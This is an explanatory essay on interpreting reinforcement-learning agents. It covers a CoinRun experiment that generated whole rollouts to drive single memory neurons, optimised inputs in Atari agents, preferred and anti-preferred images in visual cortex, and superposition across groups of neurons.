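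Searching through a diffusion model takes a lot of computation, because high-quality generation typically needs tens or hundreds of denoising steps. A search of 500 iterations through a 100-step model would need 50,000 evaluations of the model, compared with 500 for a decoder that produces its frame in one pass. Each iteration would also have to carry the gradient back through all 100 steps. Using the diffusion model only for repairs, as Graham and colleagues do, would take much less computation. With one repair every 15 iterations, the same search would need about 3,300 evaluations and no gradient through the diffusion model.

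## The CoinRun experiment on single neurons of an agent's memory

In 2021, Lee Sharkey, Daniel Braun, Joe Kwon and Max Chiswick built a generator of whole CoinRun rollouts and used it to search for rollouts that would maximise or minimise the activation of individual neurons in an agent's hidden state. For most neurons, they couldn't tell from the results what the neuron encoded.

The four worked together at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams try out a research project. That year it ran online for four months. They do not seem to have published a full paper on the experiment. The surviving sources are a short summary that AI Safety Camp posted alongside those of five other teams, the slides of a talk by Chiswick, Braun and colleagues, *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, and the unfinished draft *Saliency as causality*. LessWrong's *AI Safety Camp*, a list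 of posts about the programme, dates the summary to 28 June 2021.

### Why the search had to include the environment

A recurrent agent can store information in its hidden state, but it can also use the environment as a memory, which the team calls external memory. For example, an agent that has just jumped onto a ledge doesn't need to store that fact, because the next frame shows the character standing there.

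A gradient computed only inside the agent's network cannot trace how the agent's earlier actions affect a neuron through the game, because the game program is not differentiable. For example, if a jump at timestep 12 brings a buzzsaw into view and the buzzsaw activates a neuron at timestep 20, the gradient does not capture the link between the jump and the buzzsaw.

The team points out in the slides that a search that adjusts frames directly can also erase external memory. If the search repaints frame 15 to remove the ledge, it also removes the record of the jump. The generator of Rupprecht and colleagues keeps frames realistic but produces only one at a time, so the team could not use it to study how behaviour develops over time.

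The slides also cite *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), in which Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues work through six questions an analyst might ask about an agent. They argue that observation alone cannot answer any of them, so the analyst has to run experiments. Some experiments are easy in a simulator that contains both the agent and its environment, because a researcher can change something early in a rollout and follow its effects through both.

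### A decoder with the agent inside it

The generator is a variational autoencoder whose decoder outputs a sequence of frames, actions and internal states. The decoder contains the agent, with its weights frozen, and a recurrent environment simulator that replaces the game. The simulator is an LSTM with 1,024 units, followed by a shallow convolutional network that turns the LSTM's state into an image.

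In the draft, the team describes this design in words and leaves a placeholder for the diagram. A minimal version consistent with the description would work as follows. Let $u$ be the latent vector, $e_t$ the simulator's state, $o_t$ the frame, $h_t$ the agent's hidden state and $a_t$ its action. Then

$$e_1 = S_0(u), \qquad o_t = D(e_t), \qquad h_t = F(h_{t-1}, o_t),$$
$$a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = S(e_t, a_t).$$

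At each timestep, the simulator draws a frame, the agent updates its memory and picks an action, and the simulator uses that action to compute its next state. The team does not specify whether the agent's initial memory also comes from the latent vector or starts at zero.

Training works as it does for a single-frame autoencoder, except that the encoder receives a recorded stretch of play. It adjusts the encoder and the simulator to reduce the reconstruction error, and leaves the agent unchanged. The slides show some reconstructions next to the original recordings.

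The team based the simulator on *Recurrent Environment Simulators* (2017), which describes a simulator that takes a history of observations and actions and predicts the effects of further actions. During training, it first processes some real frames and then predicts the frames that follow. Its next state can depend on either the latest real frame or the frame it predicted. An optimised rollout has no real frames to correct the simulator, so an early mistake can affect everything after it.

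A simulator might also learn the agent's habits instead of the game's rules. If the recorded agent nearly always clears a chasm, the simulator could learn to show the character landing safely even when the agent doesn't jump. The team tested for this by replacing the trained agent with an untrained one, and then with a fixed rule that always chooses "jump right". They report that the environment stayed roughly realistic in all cases, although the figure meant to show this is missing from the draft. As a further check, the slides include a rollout that begins from recorded play and continues with random actions.

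The agent chooses actions exactly as it did in the original game, and the simulator only supplies the frames. Unlike some other agents, it does not learn a model of its environment and use it to plan.

### One gradient step, from neuron to latent vector

Suppose the target is neuron $i$ at timestep 20. The search starts with a latent vector and runs the decoder forward for 20 timesteps to obtain $h_{i,20}$. It then works backwards to calculate how a slight change in each earlier quantity would affect $h_{i,20}$.

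The neuron's value depends directly on the current frame, $o_{20}$, and on the previous memory, $h_{19}$. From the frame, the gradient passes into the simulator's state, $e_{20}$, which depends on $e_{19}$ and on the agent's action $a_{19}$. From the action, it passes back into the agent and reaches $h_{19}$, where it joins the part of the gradient that arrived directly through memory. The calculation continues in this way to the first timestep and then to the latent vector. The search updates

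$$u \leftarrow u + \eta\,\nabla_u h_{i,20},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, and generates a new rollout from the start.

A toy version with two timesteps shows what the simulator contributes. Let every quantity be a single number, with

$$e_1 = u, \quad o_1 = e_1, \quad h_1 = 0.5\,o_1, \quad a_1 = h_1,$$
$$e_2 = e_1 + 2a_1, \quad o_2 = e_2, \quad h_2 = 0.5\,h_1 + 0.5\,o_2.$$

Substituting gives $h_2 = 1.25u$, so the gradient is 1.25. Of this, 0.25 comes through the agent's memory, 0.5 through the part of the scene that persists from one frame to the next, and 0.5 through the agent's action, which changes the scene. Holding the second frame fixed would leave only the 0.25 from memory. With the full gradient and a step size of 0.1, one step from $u = 1$ raises $u$ to 1.125 and $h_2$ from 1.25 to about 1.41.

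CoinRun's discrete actions make this optimisation harder. The agent either jumps or doesn't, so a slight change in the latent vector usually leaves the action the same, and the exact gradient through the action is zero. The team writes that they passed gradients through the choice of action, but they don't explain how. A common method is to use the chosen action in the forward pass and replace it with the action probabilities in the backward pass. This gives the search an approximate direction. For example, lowering the probability of jumping from 0.6 to 0.55 may not change the rollout, but once another action becomes more likely than jumping, the character stays on the ground and the rest of the rollout may look completely different.

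Gradients can also fade over many timesteps. If each timestep passed on 80% of the gradient, only about 1% would remain after 20 timesteps. That would leave little information about how to change the start of the rollout, even if the start mattered a great deal.

### Value and action targets

Most of the targets in the slides are outputs of the agent, which have a known meaning. For the value output, the team generated some rollouts with high value and others with low value. A natural target for these is the average value over the whole rollout.

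They also searched for rollouts in which the value rises or falls. For this they took the difference between the second half of the rollout and the first. If $V_t$ is the value at timestep $t$ and the rollout has $T$ timesteps, one can write this as

$$\Delta V = \frac{2}{T}\left(\sum_{t > T/2} V_t - \sum_{t \le T/2} V_t\right).$$

Suppose the value is 0.9 for the first half of a rollout and 0.3 for the second half. Its average is 0.6 and its difference is −0.6. If the value instead stays at 0.3 throughout, the average is lower but the difference is zero. Minimising the average would therefore favour the rollout in which the value is low from the start, while minimising the difference would favour the one in which it drops. The team was interested in such drops because they may indicate failures that the agent did not predict.

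Another target was a chosen sequence of actions, such as moving backwards throughout. The slides measure success by the percentage of actions that match the sequence. That percentage changes in jumps, so a gradient search needs a smoother substitute, for instance the sum of the log-probabilities that the agent assigns to the desired actions,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_t(a_t^{*}).$$

Here $a_t^{*}$ is the desired action at timestep $t$. The agent still has to choose these actions itself, so a rollout in which it moves backwards would show circumstances that lead it to do so.

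According to AI Safety Camp's summary, the team could maximise or minimise the value and action outputs over all or part of a rollout. This is evidence that the gradients carried useful information through the simulator. Viewers can also check the results, because a rollout optimised for falling value should show the agent getting into trouble.

In a sister project at the same camp, which Sharkey co-authored, Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun and then moved the coin to random places. The agents ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, where the coin had been during training. So when a high-value rollout shows the character approaching a coin at the end of a level, the high value could come from either the coin or the end of the level.

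### Neuron 2 and the rest of the hidden state

The team then used the same search on hidden neurons. The slides show one example, "neuron 2" (the number is its index in the hidden state), with rollouts that maximise and minimise its activation and a plot of that activation during each search. The team doesn't interpret the neuron in the slides or mention it in the draft or the summary.

The example shows that the team could search for inputs that either activate or suppress a single memory neuron. They report no comparison between the optimised values and the neuron's values in ordinary levels, so we can't tell whether the optimised values lie within its reachable range. They also describe no penalty to keep the latent vector near those from training.

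In the draft, the team writes that most neurons in the hidden state were difficult to interpret. In the summary, they go further and say that individual neurons show mixed selectivity, meaning that each encodes several features in different contexts. They note that neuroscientists have found the same in animals' representations of tasks.

Mixed selectivity is a reasonable explanation for the unclear rollouts, but the rollouts alone do not establish it. A neuron with mixed selectivity might be active when a buzzsaw is ahead and the character is on the ground, and also when a coin is ahead and the character is in the air. Rollouts that maximise it might show either situation, and a viewer would struggle to see the connection. But a neuron that tracks only the time since the last jump could produce equally confusing rollouts, because the frames do not display that time.

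Recorded play could distinguish between the two. A researcher would label each timestep by what is ahead and whether the character is on the ground, then compare the neuron's average activation across the combinations. The first neuron's average would be high for two combinations. The second's would vary with the time since the last jump, if the researcher also labelled timesteps by that. The surviving documents contain no such analysis of single neurons. The neuroscience findings make mixed selectivity more plausible in advance, but they come from other networks.

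The team moved from single neurons to directions in the hidden state, which they found more meaningful. They reported that replacing a buzzsaw direction with a box direction made the agent jump onto buzzsaws more often.

### How strong the evidence is

The claim about single neurons is hard to assess, mainly because the rollouts behind it are missing. The team planned an interactive figure that would let readers choose a target and watch the optimised rollouts, showing hidden neurons by default, but the draft has only a placeholder for it. The draft also has placeholders instead of statistics on modified agents, and one sentence about directions ends in "XYZ" instead of giving their meanings.

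The team also puts no number on "most neurons", and does not say how many neurons it examined, how many rollouts it generated for each, or how it decided that a neuron was interpretable. The claim would be true but weak if the team had understood three neurons out of ten, and much stronger if it had understood five out of several hundred.

The judgement also seems to have been informal. A blind test would have helped, in which a viewer studies a neuron's optimised rollouts and then picks which of two recorded rollouts activates the neuron more. Someone who had learnt nothing about the neuron would be right half the time, and would get 15 or more out of 20 pairs right only about 2% of the time. Poor results would support the team's claim that the rollouts were uninformative. Without such a test, it remains possible that the team missed patterns another viewer might have recognised, or saw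 patterns that weren't there in the few clear cases.

I would still give the negative finding some weight, since the team had no obvious reason to want it.

 They had hoped to do for agents what researchers had done for image classifiers, where single neurons often give recognisable pictures.

### What the simulator left out

The team replaced CoinRun's background images with plain black to make the game easier to simulate, so no search using the simulator could have shown that a neuron responds to something in those images. The team does not say whether the agent also trained without them. If it trained with them, even an accurate simulated frame would have been unusual for the agent.

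The team acknowledges in the summary that the resolution of the generated frames also needed improvement. Viewers may not recognise an object in a blurry frame, and the agent's neurons may respond differently to a blurred buzzsaw than to a sharp one. The team mentions no counterpart to the saliency weights that Rupprecht and colleagues used to preserve small objects.

The simulated agent is also restricted to its most likely action at every timestep. During training, agents of this type usually sample actions from their policy, so they sometimes take less likely ones. If the most likely action has a probability of 0.9 at every timestep, about 88% of 20-step rollouts will contain at least one less likely action, such as a late jump. A neuron that is most active after a late jump might be hard to activate in the simulator even though it is often active in the game. The team recognises that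 this restriction could exclude a large share of important behaviour.

In some rollouts, the simulator also wrongly continued play after the character reached the coin. The agent never experienced this in the game, so the activity of its memory neurons after that point has no counterpart in real play. A search could exploit this error if a neuron reached an extreme value only several timesteps after the coin, because a rollout that continued that long would score highest.

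Some of these problems come from the simulator's size and design. The team calls their LSTM relatively small and primitive and expects that a more modern architecture would do better. They started training a simulator for CaveFlyer, a Procgen game with richer dynamics, but did not finish, and they doubted that a model of that size could simulate the game. The method also needs a fully differentiable agent, so it would be hard to apply to one with symbolic components.

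### The comparison with vision networks

The team took the unclear rollouts as a hint that agents should be interpreted differently from convolutional image classifiers. But their agent's hidden neurons differ from a classifier's in two ways, since the network was trained by reinforcement learning and the neurons are part of a memory. Either difference could explain the unclear rollouts, as could the use of a learned simulator.

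*Understanding RL Vision*, a study of another CoinRun agent, helps to separate these explanations. Its agent was convolutional, and one hidden layer had features that detect objects in the game. So reinforcement learning does not by itself prevent a network from having recognisable features, even in CoinRun. However, the researchers found those features with dimensionality reduction, which combines many neurons, so the study doesn't show that single neurons in that layer were any clearer than those in the memory of Sharkey and colleagues' agent.

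A fairer comparison would apply the same search to every layer of one agent. The team studied only the hidden state and listed a layer-by-layer analysis as future work. If early visual neurons gave clear rollouts and memory neurons did not, a poor simulator would be a less likely explanation for the unclear rollouts, because the same simulator would have produced both sets.

### Code, later write-ups and related work

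As of October 2026, the experiment seems to have no public code, finished account or replication. The summary from AI Safety Camp links to code repositories for two of the other teams, but only to slides for this one. LessWrong lists posts about the camp up to November 2025, and none is a later report on the project. Sharkey has continued to work on interpretability, and his papers in ML Anthology's *Sharkey, Lee* include a survey of the field's open problems and a study of networks that researchers can interpret from their weights.

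Anyone repeating the experiment could start with the code Koch and colleagues released for training agents on CoinRun and other Procgen games, but would have to build the simulator and the search themselves.

Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues (2022) describe the closest later method in *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They train a variational autoencoder on an agent's observations together with variables that describe the outcome of its behaviour. To find plausible situations with a different outcome, they move through the latent space by following gradients or interpolating towards stored examples. The method targets these outcomes, so it leaves the question about single memory neurons open.

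Other researchers have since studied the internals of game-playing agents without generating rollouts for single neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) examines maze agents from the published version of Koch and colleagues' project. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and found that it uses learned representations of concepts to form plans and choose actions.

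*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports the result most similar to the team's finding, in another maze agent that has to reach several targets in sequence. The researchers expected that particular channels might track particular targets, but found that the network tends to reuse the same channels when it switches targets. Sparse autoencoders trained on those layers learnt the same kind of encoding, which the researchers took as confirmation that the channels were not specialised. This makes it more believable that units in the CoinRun agent also lacked fixed roles, although the maze study concerns whole channels in a different agent and is only weak evidence about single neurons in a memory.

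## The view that the optimised input shows what a neuron detects

Researchers who hold this view first look for the input that activates a neuron most strongly, which they call its preferred input, a term from neuroscience. In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) trace the search for preferred inputs back to the first recordings from sensory neurons, around 1940. In 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel identified edges at particular angles as the preferred inputs of neurons in the early visual cortex, and later researchers reported neurons that respond only to pictures of one celebrity. These descriptions were incomplete but specific enough for other researchers to test.

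### Why one input might describe a neuron

For a very simple neuron, the preferred input is a complete description. Suppose a neuron's value is $h(x) = w \cdot x$, with no constant term. As shown earlier, its maximum among inputs of length $\rho$ is at $x^{+} = \rho w / \|w\|$, so for any other input $x$

$$h(x) = h(x^{+})\,\frac{x \cdot x^{+}}{\rho^2}.$$

Someone who knows only the preferred input and its activation can therefore calculate the neuron's response to every other input. An input of the same length whose cosine similarity with $x^{+}$ is 0.5 produces half the maximum activation. Adding a ReLU only turns the negative values into zeros.

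This formula fails for neurons deeper in a network, where the preferred input is a single point on a complicated function. Defenders of the view can accept this, since they treat the optimised input as a first guess about the neuron to check against recorded observations.

They also argue that optimisation separates the causes of a neuron's activation from features that merely occur alongside them. For example, the submarine in Seaquest can blink when it is about to run out of oxygen, when the oxygen meter is also nearly empty. Let $s$ be the strength of the blinking and $m$ the emptiness of the meter, and suppose a neuron's value is $2s + 0m$. In recorded play $s$ and $m$ rise together, so the neuron's activation correlates with both. The gradient with respect to $(s, m)$ is $(2, 0)$, so the search makes the submarine blink but leaves the meter unchanged.

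Optimisation can separate two features that occur together in play only if the search can produce one without the other, which a generator trained on recorded play may be unable to do. *Feature Visualization* describes a trade-off in which weakly constrained searches avoid misleading correlations but produce images that have less to do with how the network is really used. The less an optimised image resembles the game, therefore, the better the search can isolate what causes the neuron to respond.

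### Neurons in Atari agents

Such and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence from agents. They used both recorded frames and optimised inputs to study agents trained with seven algorithms.

The researchers found their clearest example, a neuron that responds to the submarine in Seaquest, using recorded frames. It is in the third convolutional layer of an agent trained with Ape-X, a variant of DQN that learns from many games played in parallel. The researchers made videos that showed the game next to the activations of all the agent's neurons, and noticed that the brightest neuron in this layer followed the submarine. They then ran the agent on recorded observations, sorted these by the filter's highest activation, and cut out the part of the screen that produced each peak. These patches confirmed that the filter responded most strongly to submarines.

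They found no such neuron in agents trained with evolutionary algorithms, where activity seemed to be spread over more neurons. So whether an agent has a neuron with a clear preferred input may depend on how it was trained.

Image patches also showed that a first-layer filter in another Seaquest agent always peaked at the same place on the screen. The researchers suggest that later layers may use it as a reference point for locating objects. A pixel search with random shifts would probably miss this fixed position, just as it could miss a neuron's response to CoinRun's speed squares.

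Such and colleagues optimised inputs for agents trained with DQN and with Rainbow, a more sophisticated variant. They started from four frames of random noise and shifted the frames by a few pixels during the search. For some images, they added penalties that encouraged smoothness and set irrelevant pixels to zero.

In Freeway, a game about crossing a road with several lanes of traffic, the researchers optimised inputs for the first three neurons of each agent's fully connected layer. One of Rainbow's three neurons seemed to capture the lanes. The example is more credible because the researchers took the first three neurons instead of picking the three clearest, but it is the only one of the six they single out as meaningful.

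They also optimised inputs for the agents' outputs in Seaquest. DQN outputs a single Q-value for each action, while Rainbow outputs probabilities for different amounts of future reward. Rainbow's first output neuron represents the probability of a low reward, and the input that maximised it seemed to show the submarine's location and the seabed. Neither maximising nor minimising DQN's outputs gave a readable image, which is consistent with Rupprecht and colleagues' failed pixel searches.

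The difference may arise because a Q-value averages over everything that might happen next, so many unrelated changes to the screen can raise it slightly. The probability of one kind of outcome may depend on fewer things. But the two agents were also trained differently, so we cannot tell from this comparison what caused the difference.

The view is best supported when the optimised input and image patches from recorded frames agree. For one neuron in the third convolutional layer of the Rainbow agent, the optimised input contained objects that blinked from frame to frame. In the image patches, the same neuron responded most when the submarine was blinking and about to explode for lack of oxygen. The two methods can mislead for different reasons, because an optimised input can be unrealistic and a recorded frame can contain features that only correlate with what the neuron detects. They are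 therefore unlikely to both indicate blinking by mistake.

The researchers could not interpret the optimised input for another neuron in that layer. The patches showed that this neuron responded most when the submarine was close to the surface. The researchers also tuned the regularisation for this layer by hand to get better-looking images, so their expectations could have influenced the result.

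### A neuron that predicts a simulated human's anger

Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, found a neuron with a seemingly clear meaning without optimising any inputs. He trained DQN agents in a small grid world with a simulated human. The agent earned reward by pressing a button to collect apples. If it took too many, the human became angry and started taking the agent's apples. The agent could scare the human away with an electric fence, but using the fence reduced the agent's reward at every timestep, so the best strategy was to activate it only when the human was about to become angry.

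Wichers then tried to predict from the agent's last hidden layer whether the human was content, rather than angry or scared away by the fence. He measured the predictions by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Each method learned from only 50 labelled examples.

| What the prediction uses | AUC, agent penalised when the human takes apples | AUC, agent not penalised |
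|---|---|---|
| All activations in the last hidden layer | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| The single best activation | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| The image of the environment | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The best single activation did nearly as well as a neural network that used the whole layer and better than a network trained on the image itself. Wichers concluded that a single neuron represents most of the agent's information about the human's preferences.

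The penalised agents' result of 0.88 is less impressive given that the best neuron in the unpenalised agents reached 0.73, even though the human did not affect those agents' reward. Over half of the penalised agents' advantage over guessing could come from features that an agent learns anyway, such as the number of apples on the screen. The rise from 0.73 to 0.88 is better evidence that agents learn more about the human when the human affects their reward.

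But a neuron can predict the human's anger without responding to the human. Suppose the neuron counts the apples that the agent has taken. It would predict anger well, because taking apples causes anger, even if nothing about the human affected its activation. Activation maximisation could help, since a search could change the apples and the human separately and show which of them raises the neuron's value. It would not show whether the neuron affects the agent's decision to activate the fence. That would require setting the neuron's value directly, which Wichers does not report doing.

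### Driving chosen neurons in the brain

The best evidence that optimised inputs can capture what drives a neuron comes from experiments on animal brains. Researchers cannot compute a gradient through a living neuron, so they train an artificial network to predict the neuron's responses to images. They then use the network to find an image that should drive the neuron strongly, and show that image to the animal. If the search has exploited an error in the network, the real neuron will not respond as predicted.

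Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, did this kind of experiment in V4, an intermediate area of the primate visual cortex. They recorded from neural sites, each of which can pick up the activity of more than one neuron. Their synthesised images pushed the activity of chosen sites beyond naturally occurring levels. The network therefore captured real causes of the sites' activity well enough to predict responses to images unlike any the animal would normally see.

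They also aimed to drive one site while holding others down. A simple target for this kind of search is

$$h_i(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \ne i} h_j(x),$$

where $n$ is the number of other sites. For example, suppose one image produces activations of 10, 9 and 8 at three sites, while another produces 7, 1 and 2. A search that only maximises the first site would choose the first image. The target above gives the first image a score of 1.5 and the second a score of 5.5, so this search would choose the second.

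Bashivan and colleagues describe their control over whole populations as unprecedented but not yet perfect. Even partial success weakens the objection that an optimised image reveals little about a neuron because it also activates many others. If an image activates one site but not its neighbours, we can learn something about that site in particular from what the image contains.

The same search would be easier in an agent, because the researcher has the actual network and can compute its gradients exactly. But in an agent, as in the experiment, a response above any natural level is outside the neuron's reachable range. The image that produces it shows what can activate the neuron, which may differ from what usually does.

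### Inputs that suppress a neuron

Minimising a neuron's activation is uninformative if the neuron is silent on most inputs, because almost any input will produce the minimum. But some neurons may have particular inputs that suppress them. Gondur and colleagues call these anti-preferred images and looked for them in area V4 of macaque monkeys. They had expected the images with the lowest responses to be mostly featureless, like a blank grey screen.

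They trained networks to predict the responses of individual neurons and ran 500,000 natural images through each network. For every neuron, they kept the ten images with the highest predicted response and the ten with the lowest. In a later session they showed these images to the animal, mixed with hundreds of randomly chosen ones. For a typical neuron, the response to the top ten images was higher than 98.5% of the responses to random images, and the response to the bottom ten was lower than 94.5% of them.

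The anti-preferred images also suppressed the neurons below their response to a blank grey screen. A blank screen has no contrast, so low contrast is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Gondur and colleagues used gradients to synthesise images that suppressed the modelled neurons, and these images were as varied and specific as the ones that excited them.

Franke, Karantzas and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*. They modelled hundreds of neurons in V4 and in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and searched for the images that activated each neuron most and least, both with gradients and by testing 1.2 million natural images. Many neurons had a raised baseline activity, which one set of features increased and a different set reduced. For these neurons, the least activating images resembled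 each other about as much as the most activating ones did.

Their work also shows that minimisation can fail for sparse neurons, which responded strongly to a few images and stayed near their baseline for the rest. For each neuron, the researchers took the test image with the lowest predicted response and checked where its real response ranked. It ranked near the bottom for neurons with a raised baseline, but could rank almost anywhere for sparse ones. The models still predicted the sparse neurons' strongest responses well.

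One reviewer of *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* pointed out that only about half of the V4 neurons had models that predicted their responses with high confidence. The researchers replied that V4 neurons are more complex and that their models lacked some context, such as earlier images, and they had left out the poorly modelled neurons. The reviewer also questioned whether they had fully controlled for contrast. The researchers agreed that some effect of contrast could remain, particularly for suppression. Gondur and colleagues' comparison with a grey screen helps here, since it gave a consistent result in separate recordings.

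### When minimisation is informative in an agent

Minimising a neuron's activation is informative when the resulting input is structured, because only certain inputs can then suppress the neuron. In that case, maximising alone would show only half of what the neuron does, as with the tanh neuron that is high before a jump and low before a drop.

For a neuron that is a plain weighted sum, the input that minimises its activation adds little information, because it is the negative of the input that maximises it. By contrast, Gondur and colleagues found that knowing a V4 neuron's anti-preferred feature gives little information about its preferred one, and that the preferred images alone were not enough to predict the neuron's responses to other images. Models trained on both preferred and anti-preferred images did better than models trained on preferred images alone.

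The responses of artificial neurons are often less balanced than those of real neurons. Gondur and colleagues measured the skewness of both, which is the average cubed difference from the mean, in standard deviations. A value near 0 suggests tails on both sides, and a value of about 2 or more suggests a single tail of high responses. The median was 0.87 for their V4 neurons. In ResNet50, an image classifier, the median after the ReLU was 0.99 for an early layer, 2.06 for a middle layer and 4.43 for a late one.

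In a separate test, people had to predict how neurons would respond to images. They used the anti-preferred images for V4 neurons but not for units in an artificial network.

The same measure could help identify which of an agent's neurons are worth minimising. A neuron that is at 0 on 90% of recorded frames and at 1 on the rest has a skewness of about 2.7, so its minimum probably means little. A neuron that is at −1 on 10% of frames, at 1 on another 10%, and at 0 otherwise has a skewness of 0, and its minimum may be as informative as its maximum. But a neuron that is at 0 on half the frames and at 1 on the other half also has a skewness of 0, and its minimum may only mean that it is off. Looking at the whole distribution before searching would distinguish these two cases. In the CoinRun experiment, the memory neurons would have been natural candidates for minimising, since neurons in a recurrent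 layer can often take both positive and negative values.

### When one image hides other preferences

The most common objection to this view is that a neuron may respond to several kinds of input, while the search returns only one. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2025) distinguish a neuron's selectivity, meaning the features that evoke its strongest response, from its invariance, meaning the changes to those features that leave the response high. A single optimised image shows the selectivity but little of the invariance.

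According to Neuroscience News' *AI Models Predict New Vision Mechanisms in Real Brains*, researchers in Göttingen predicted that some neurons in the mouse visual cortex have receptive fields with two parts, which process texture and spatial arrangement separately. Experiments on live mice at Stanford confirmed the prediction. A single best image for such a neuron would show one texture in one arrangement, so a viewer couldn't tell which details had to stay the same for the neuron to respond strongly.

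*Feature Visualization* describes a neuron in an image classifier whose optimised image contained eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the neuron responded to the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then optimised several images at once while rewarding differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, but they all had the texture of fur. Real photographs mostly confirmed that the neuron responded to this texture. One photograph that activated it showed a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

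The reward for being different works as follows. For each image $a$, the researchers compute a table $G^a$ that records which pairs of filters in a layer respond together:

$$G^a_{ij} = \sum_{p} f^a_i(p)\,f^a_j(p),$$

where $f^a_i(p)$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $p$. They then add the following term to the neuron's activation and maximise the two together:

$$C = -\sum_a \sum_{b \ne a} \cos(G^a, G^b).$$

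The tables don't record where on the image the filters respond. If two images show the same pattern but one has it further to the left, their tables are almost identical and the pair gets close to the lowest score. If one image activates only the first filter and the other only the second, the cosine is 0 and the pair gets the highest score possible with ReLU filters. The search therefore has to vary what the images contain, because moving the same pattern around barely raises the score.

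Such a search can also create differences that have nothing to do with the neuron. *Feature Visualization* warns that pushing images to differ can add irrelevant details, such as eyes, or make the images vary in unnatural ways. For a neuron that responded to balls, the method produced several types of ball but did not separate them as cleanly as a person might like.

Another solution is to start each search from a different recorded input, so that the searches may find different things the neuron responds to. *Feature Visualization* reports that this had limited success in early work on image classifiers, but it may suit agents, because their recorded play is easy to sort into situations. For a CoinRun neuron, some searches could start from jumps over a chasm and others from runs along flat ground. If the search uses a generator of rollouts, the generator's encoder could turn each recorded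 sequence into a starting latent vector.

Running more searches also reduces the chance of missing a pattern that the neuron responds to. If 10% of starting points lead to a given pattern, a single search misses it 90% of the time, while 20 independent searches all miss it about 12% of the time. But more searches won't find a pattern that none of the starting points can lead to, so even a varied set of samples can't prove that the neuron responds to no other patterns.

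The extra images led to a simpler description of the fur neuron, but they don't always do so. Another neuron in *Feature Visualization* responded to cats' faces, foxes' faces and the bodies of cars, and the photographs that activated it showed the same mixture. Optimisation had correctly found several kinds of input that activated the neuron, but they did not belong to one recognisable concept. The researchers took such examples as a sign that single neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

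## The view that groups of neurons carry the meaning

On this view, a feature such as "buzzsaw ahead" corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons, rather than to a single neuron. Each neuron contributes to several directions, which would help explain why one neuron can respond to both cats' faces and car bodies. The input that maximises one neuron would then blend several features and reveal little about any one of them.

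The search itself needs only a small change. If $h(x)$ is the list of activations in a layer and $d$ is a list of weights with length 1, the new target is

$$d \cdot h(x) = \sum_i d_i\,h_i(x).$$

A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. The two sides disagree about which $d$ to use.

### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three features: a buzzsaw, a coin and an enemy. Let $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ be 1 when these are on the screen and 0 when they are not. If each neuron responded to only one feature, the layer would lose the third. A symmetrical way to keep all three is to place their directions 120 degrees apart, for example with these weights:

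| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw ($f_1$) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Coin ($f_2$) | −0.97 | 0.26 |
| Enemy ($f_3$) | 0.26 | −0.97 |

Neurons 1 and 2 both respond to all three features (buzzsaw, enemy and coin). Neuron 1 reaches its maximum, 0.97, when a buzzsaw and an enemy are present without a coin, so a viewer might conclude that it detects hazards, but that label fits only by accident. Neuron 2 reaches the same maximum for a buzzsaw and a coin, which have nothing obvious in common.

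A search along the buzzsaw's own direction, $d = (0.71, 0.71)$, gives a clearer answer. The target becomes

$$d \cdot h = f_1 - 0.5f_2 - 0.5f_3,$$

which is highest when there is a buzzsaw and nothing else.

In this arrangement, features interfere with each other when they occur together. With a buzzsaw and a coin on the screen, the activation along the buzzsaw's direction is only 0.5. With all three features present, both neurons output 0, as they do for an empty screen. If each feature is present independently on 5% of frames, two or more coincide on only about 0.7% of frames, but if each is present on half the frames, two or more coincide on half of all frames. The layer's output would then often fail to distinguish one scene from another.

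### Superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, study when a network adopts this kind of arrangement. They use "superposition" for a network's representing more features than it has dimensions. Their small networks compress a list of features $f$ into a shorter list $h = Wf$ and then reconstruct the original as

$$\hat{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

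If the network had no ReLU and all features were equally important, its error would behave like

$$\sum_i \left(1 - \|W_i\|^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} (W_i \cdot W_j)^2,$$

where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out and the second is the cost of interference. In the example above, dropping one feature and giving each of the others its own neuron costs 1. Keeping all three at full strength costs 1.5, because each of the six ordered pairs adds $(-0.5)^2$. Weakening all three reduces the total to 1 at best, so a linear network gains nothing from the third feature.

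The ReLU changes this result. When only one feature is present and $b$ is zero, the interference terms become $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j)^2$. Every such dot product in the example is −0.5, so the ReLU sets the interference to 0 and the third feature adds no loss. Interference increases the loss only when features occur together, which is why superposition depends on features being rare.

The researchers confirmed this by training networks to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

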